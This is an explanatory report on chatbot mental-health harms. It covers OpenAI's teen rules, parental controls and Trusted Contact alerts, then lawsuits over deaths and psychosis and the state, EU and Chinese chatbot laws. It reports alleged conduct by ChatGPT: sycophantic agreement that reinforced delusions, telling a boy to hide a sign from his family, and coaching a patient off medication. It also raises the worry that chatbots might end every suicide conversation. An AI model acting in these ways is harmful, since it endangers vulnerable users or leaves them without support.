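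Age checks let a company apply stricter rules to children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to limit what ChatGPT says about weapons and security systems to users classified as teenagers, even in chats that seem harmless. If the company mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, she doesn't get this protection. It can also mistake adults for teenagers and give them poorer answers. Stricter rules don't guarantee good replies. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

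Since September 2025, OpenAI's parental controls have let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes "encouraging engagement from families" with these controls. That indicates some families use them, but it isn't evidence that they protect teenagers.

In May 2026 OpenAI extended alerts to adult users (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that mentions self-harm and asks them to check in, but doesn't include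 any of the chat's contents.

This design deals with several of the dangers of alerts. The user chooses the contact, gets a warning first and keeps the conversation private, and a person checks for false alarms. But the feature can help only those who set it up. Suppose that 1,000 adults have a suicidal crisis while using ChatGPT, 5% of them have named a contact, the system catches 60% of those cases, and half of the contacts respond in time. Then

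$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 15$$

The feature reaches 15 people. With these invented figures, raising enrolment to 20% would help more people than perfect detection would. OpenAI has not published figures on outcomes.

Futurism's *OpenAI Says It Will Let Users Add Trusted Contacts* made a related criticism when OpenAI first announced the feature. People would see no reason to enrol unless they already knew that chatbots can endanger their mental health, and OpenAI did not warn new users. John Jacquez, a man with schizoaffective disorder who is suing the company, told Futurism that he would never have touched ChatGPT if he had known it could reinforce delusions. Some people also confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone they know to find out.

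The feature also covers only self-harm, so it would not have alerted anyone to Bowen Wan's plan for her medicine or to Stein-Erik Soelberg's beliefs about his mother, unless they had also written about harming themselves.

### Sharing records of harm

After release, a developer can keep measuring how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on new models. Anderson and colleagues want developers to repeat the same well-being tests after each major update. Doing so might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release.

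Tests can only cover harms that someone has thought of. Drug makers face a similar problem, so they collect reports of suspected side effects and pass serious ones to regulators, who look for patterns that trials were too small to detect. AI companies could do the same for suspected harm from chatbots. A useful report would include the model version, the length of the conversation, whether memory was on, which safeguards activated, and what happened to the person afterwards. With consent, researchers could link reports to medical records.

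OpenAI and Anthropic's collaboration with Transluce is a modest step in this direction, but it supplied information about how people use chatbots for support rather than records of who came to harm. A reporting system would also have problems. Chat logs are hard to anonymise, companies facing lawsuits have reasons not to collect evidence against themselves, and publicity about one case can prompt many similar reports. Without a comparison group, the reports could help identify a model version that might be harmful, but couldn't be used to measure how much harm it caused.

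### Which measures have the best evidence

No trial has shown that any of these measures prevents deaths, psychosis or financial ruin, so the ranking is based mainly on evidence about how models reply.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retraining the model with clinicians' help | Company estimates, clinicians' ratings, and outside tests that also found newer OpenAI models safer | Outside tests compare whole models, so they can't isolate the training |
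| 2 | Assessing delusions and writing advice before each reply | Independent simulations with matched conversations | Weaker models often misjudge who is delusional |
| 3 | Replacing a risky reply | A controlled simulation with a small effect | Untested in a real product |
| 4 | Safety summaries and detection across conversations | OpenAI's internal tests | No starting rates and no outside test |
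| 5 | Breaks, memory controls, age checks and alerts | Plausible reasons to expect a benefit | No published data on outcomes |
| 6 | Rewards based on later well-being, and shared records of harm | Arguments and comparisons with other fields | Nobody has tried them at scale |

A developer can reasonably introduce a break reminder on weak evidence and then measure its effect, because the reminder is easy to add and remove. Alerting relatives or basing rewards on users' later well-being could do more good but also more damage, so a randomised trial matters more for these measures.

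## What do courts and lawmakers now require?

Companies adopted most of the safeguards described so far voluntarily and could drop them. Lawmakers now require a few, mainly crisis referrals, reminders that a chatbot isn't a person, and protections for minors. Courts could impose broader duties, but as of early December 2026 no court had decided whether a chatbot caused a user's death or illness. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), even whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible is an open question.

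### How plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable

Most of the private suits rely on product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. They base the design and warning claims on both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, they would have to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which they would have to prove for negligence.

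A design claim concerns features that every user receives. In a motion covering eight cases, plaintiffs' lawyers list persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations. A failure-to-warn claim can succeed even if the design was reasonable, as long as the company should have told users about a danger. John Jacquez says he would have avoided ChatGPT if he had known the risk, which supports this kind of claim.

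Four of the eight suits add a claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. All four rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also relies on the state's manslaughter law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Deliberate encouragement may be hard to prove because training can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it.

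Bowen Wan's parents base part of their case on OpenAI's own Model Spec. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the document makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule, while users can more easily override its guidance on regulated medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and should have set one for prescriptions. The copyright rule is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule for prescriptions, but not that the model would have followed it through weeks of conversation.

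Her parents also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a similar claim by a man who says ChatGPT advised him on mental-health treatment.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability traditionally applies to goods, not services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its California filings, according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026). In October 2026 it also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). Plaintiffs could still try to prove ordinary negligence if a court accepted this argument, so the *National Law Review* article's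 claim that it would decide the cases seems too strong.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, came closest to an answer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. According to *National Law Review*, the judge decided that the chatbot was a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

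Each description is partly right. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, rather than claims about the ideas expressed in it. But she was deciding only whether the case could continue, and her ruling doesn't bind California's courts. The case settled before she reached the merits, so she never decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused Sewell's death.

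Sycophancy is especially hard to classify as either an app's design or its ideas. A tendency to agree is part of the design, but users encounter it only as words. When ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg that his suspicions were credible, it was both showing that tendency and expressing an idea.

### Misuse, causation and harm to other people

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its terms by using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Misuse is a stronger defence when a company could not have foreseen it. This use seems quite predictable, given OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent each week.

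California juries usually decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the only cause. A jury could accept that Adam was suicidal long before he used ChatGPT and still find that its advice to hide a sign from his family contributed to his death. The jury could also find that he would have died anyway.

The deaths of Soelberg and his mother raise separate questions about whether the same ChatGPT conversations caused each one. Her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case in April 2026. He reasoned that ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused one death but not the other. The ruling was procedural, so it doesn't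 favour either side's account of what happened.

Other suits concern people who never used the chatbot. Michigan Public describes seven federal suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities even though her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning".

In November, OpenAI argued that it doesn't share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Therapists do know their patients far better than OpenAI knows its users, and false reports could harm many innocent people, but the argument is weaker for an account already flagged for planned violence.

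OpenAI also denies liability for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). After some plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

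In some places, people who suffered no physical injury may have no product-liability claim. Mondaq cites a December 2025 decision in which a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because state law required a physical injury. Nadia, who lost her savings and her sister, would face the same obstacle in New York.

### Free speech and Section 230

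Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for material that other people post. A chatbot writes its own replies, so this defence is weaker for a chatbot than for a social network. Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design.

That approach has worked against social media companies. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) notes that Meta expects to win on appeal. Even if Meta loses, the precedent may be hard to apply to chatbots, because a court can separate an endless feed from the posts in it more easily than it can separate sycophancy from a chatbot's replies.

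AI companies can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court awards of damages. The judge in *Garcia* allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) summarises this ruling as a rejection of the defence. The case later settled, leaving open whether the chatbot's output was speech.

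### Where the lawsuits stand

*Raine* is still undecided. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, coordinated it with 11 other suits, including those of Suzanne Adams's estate, Allan Brooks and John Jacquez. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over. *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, published by Lanier Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs, later put the number of coordinated suits at 19.

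Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly on product-liability and failure-to-warn theories. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints and counted five new private ones.

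The eight states allege that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance, a danger to the community's health and safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they want changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, civil penalties, damages and some of OpenAI's profits. They also want to restrict the company's development of self-improving AI, which has little to do with how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

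Florida and the eight states have not proved their allegations. The consumer-protection claims depend mainly on what OpenAI told the public, so the states might win them without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Such a win could still lead to changes in the product.

Three of October's private suits came from Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that expects them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that it alerted nobody. They want children's access restricted until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what they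 describe as psychosis induced by ChatGPT.

### What the statutes oblige companies to do

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes like customer service. A general chatbot like ChatGPT could qualify because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it.

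The operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

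From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because detection improved, and it doesn't measure whether anyone got help.

New York's companion-chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and protects both adults and minors. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, so a company could argue that its general-purpose chatbot isn't covered.

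In August 2025, Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

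A broader ban in the European Union's AI Act has been in force since February 2025. Companies may not sell or use an AI system that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and it covers harm to another person as well as to the user. National authorities enforce it with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

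A chronic psychotic disorder could probably count as a disability under that ban, but a week of sleeplessness or a recent bereavement would be harder to classify as one. It is also unclear whether a model that flatters everyone "exploits" the few people it harms.

China's internet regulator oversees rules on human-like interaction services that took effect in July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft went well beyond crisis messages. It barred providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in serious cases, and have a person take over when a user expressed an intention to die by suicide. The draft also included a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and advance notice when a provider withdrew a feature. The rules in force may differ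 in some of these details.

### Inquiries, a letter and Congress

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teenagers. The agency issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they require information but don't change how any chatbot must behave.

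In December 2025, dozens of state and territorial attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They requested independent audits, public reporting of incidents, and direct notices to users whom these outputs might have harmed. The letter addresses the harms in the 19 chat logs more directly than any of the American statutes do, but it isn't binding. A direct notice could reach people who have stopped using the app, though someone who still believes the delusion might dismiss the notice as censorship.

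No federal statute appears to impose duties specific to companion chatbots. Senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to keep AI companions away from minors, but it would create duties only if enacted. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight states did not wait for federal AI rules.

### Which harms the rules reach

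| Rule | Long conversations | Dependence | Withdrawal of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No specific duty | No duty |
| New York's companion law | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | No specific duty | No duty |
| Illinois's therapy law | No duty | No specific duty | No duty |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Only if it leads to significant harm through exploitation | Only if it leads to significant harm through exploitation | No duty |
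| China's December 2025 draft | Reminder to pause after two hours | Assessment and intervention | Advance notice |

The American rules mainly apply when a user mentions suicide. OpenAI says Adam Raine had already received many crisis referrals, so California's duty to prevent self-harm content might have mattered more in his case, if it covers a message telling a boy to hide a sign from his family. Neither state's crisis rule clearly covers Bowen Wan's questions about her medicine or Soelberg's beliefs about his mother.

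Reminders every three hours would also miss many delusional spirals. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night for two months spends about 120 hours with it without seeing a reminder. And a notice that the chatbot is AI doesn't contradict a user's belief that the AI is conscious.

No American or European rule in the table requires companies to give notice before retiring a model. Any such duty would need an exception for urgent withdrawals.

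### Objections on privacy, support and speech

Protecting minors may require age checks, and detecting crises requires software to monitor intimate conversations. SB 243 limits the intrusion on privacy by applying its rules for minors only when the operator knows the user is a minor, but this gives companies a reason not to learn users' ages. China's draft would intrude much more, because providers can't measure dependence without analysing how users feel. Lawmakers could avoid some of this conflict between protection and privacy by requiring tests with simulated users before release, which don't involve reading anyone's messages.

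Limits on AI therapy could also leave untreated people without support, even though the Therabot trial suggests that a purpose-built chatbot might help some of them. Illinois's law would apparently prevent a company from offering Therabot directly to the public as therapy. Supporters can fairly reply that a four-week trial is not enough to replace a professional's judgement, and that the law still allows self-help. But a law that depends on how a product is labelled could keep out a tested chatbot while people keep confiding in untested general ones that don't claim to offer therapy.

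The free-speech objection is that companies afraid of lawsuits will make chatbots withhold useful information. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, compares the chatbot suits with a case about *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two people relied on the book, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of lawsuits could stop people from writing about anything dangerous.

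The concern applies to chatbots too, since a company that feared liability for every conversation about suicide might have its chatbot end them all, which could leave a lonely user feeling rejected. But a chatbot can respond when a user falls ill, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Bowen Wan, while a book gives every reader the same text. FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may not treat all of a chatbot's functions alike. A court could protect general information about a medicine and still hold a company responsible for a chatbot that urges a particular patient to continue after a seizure.
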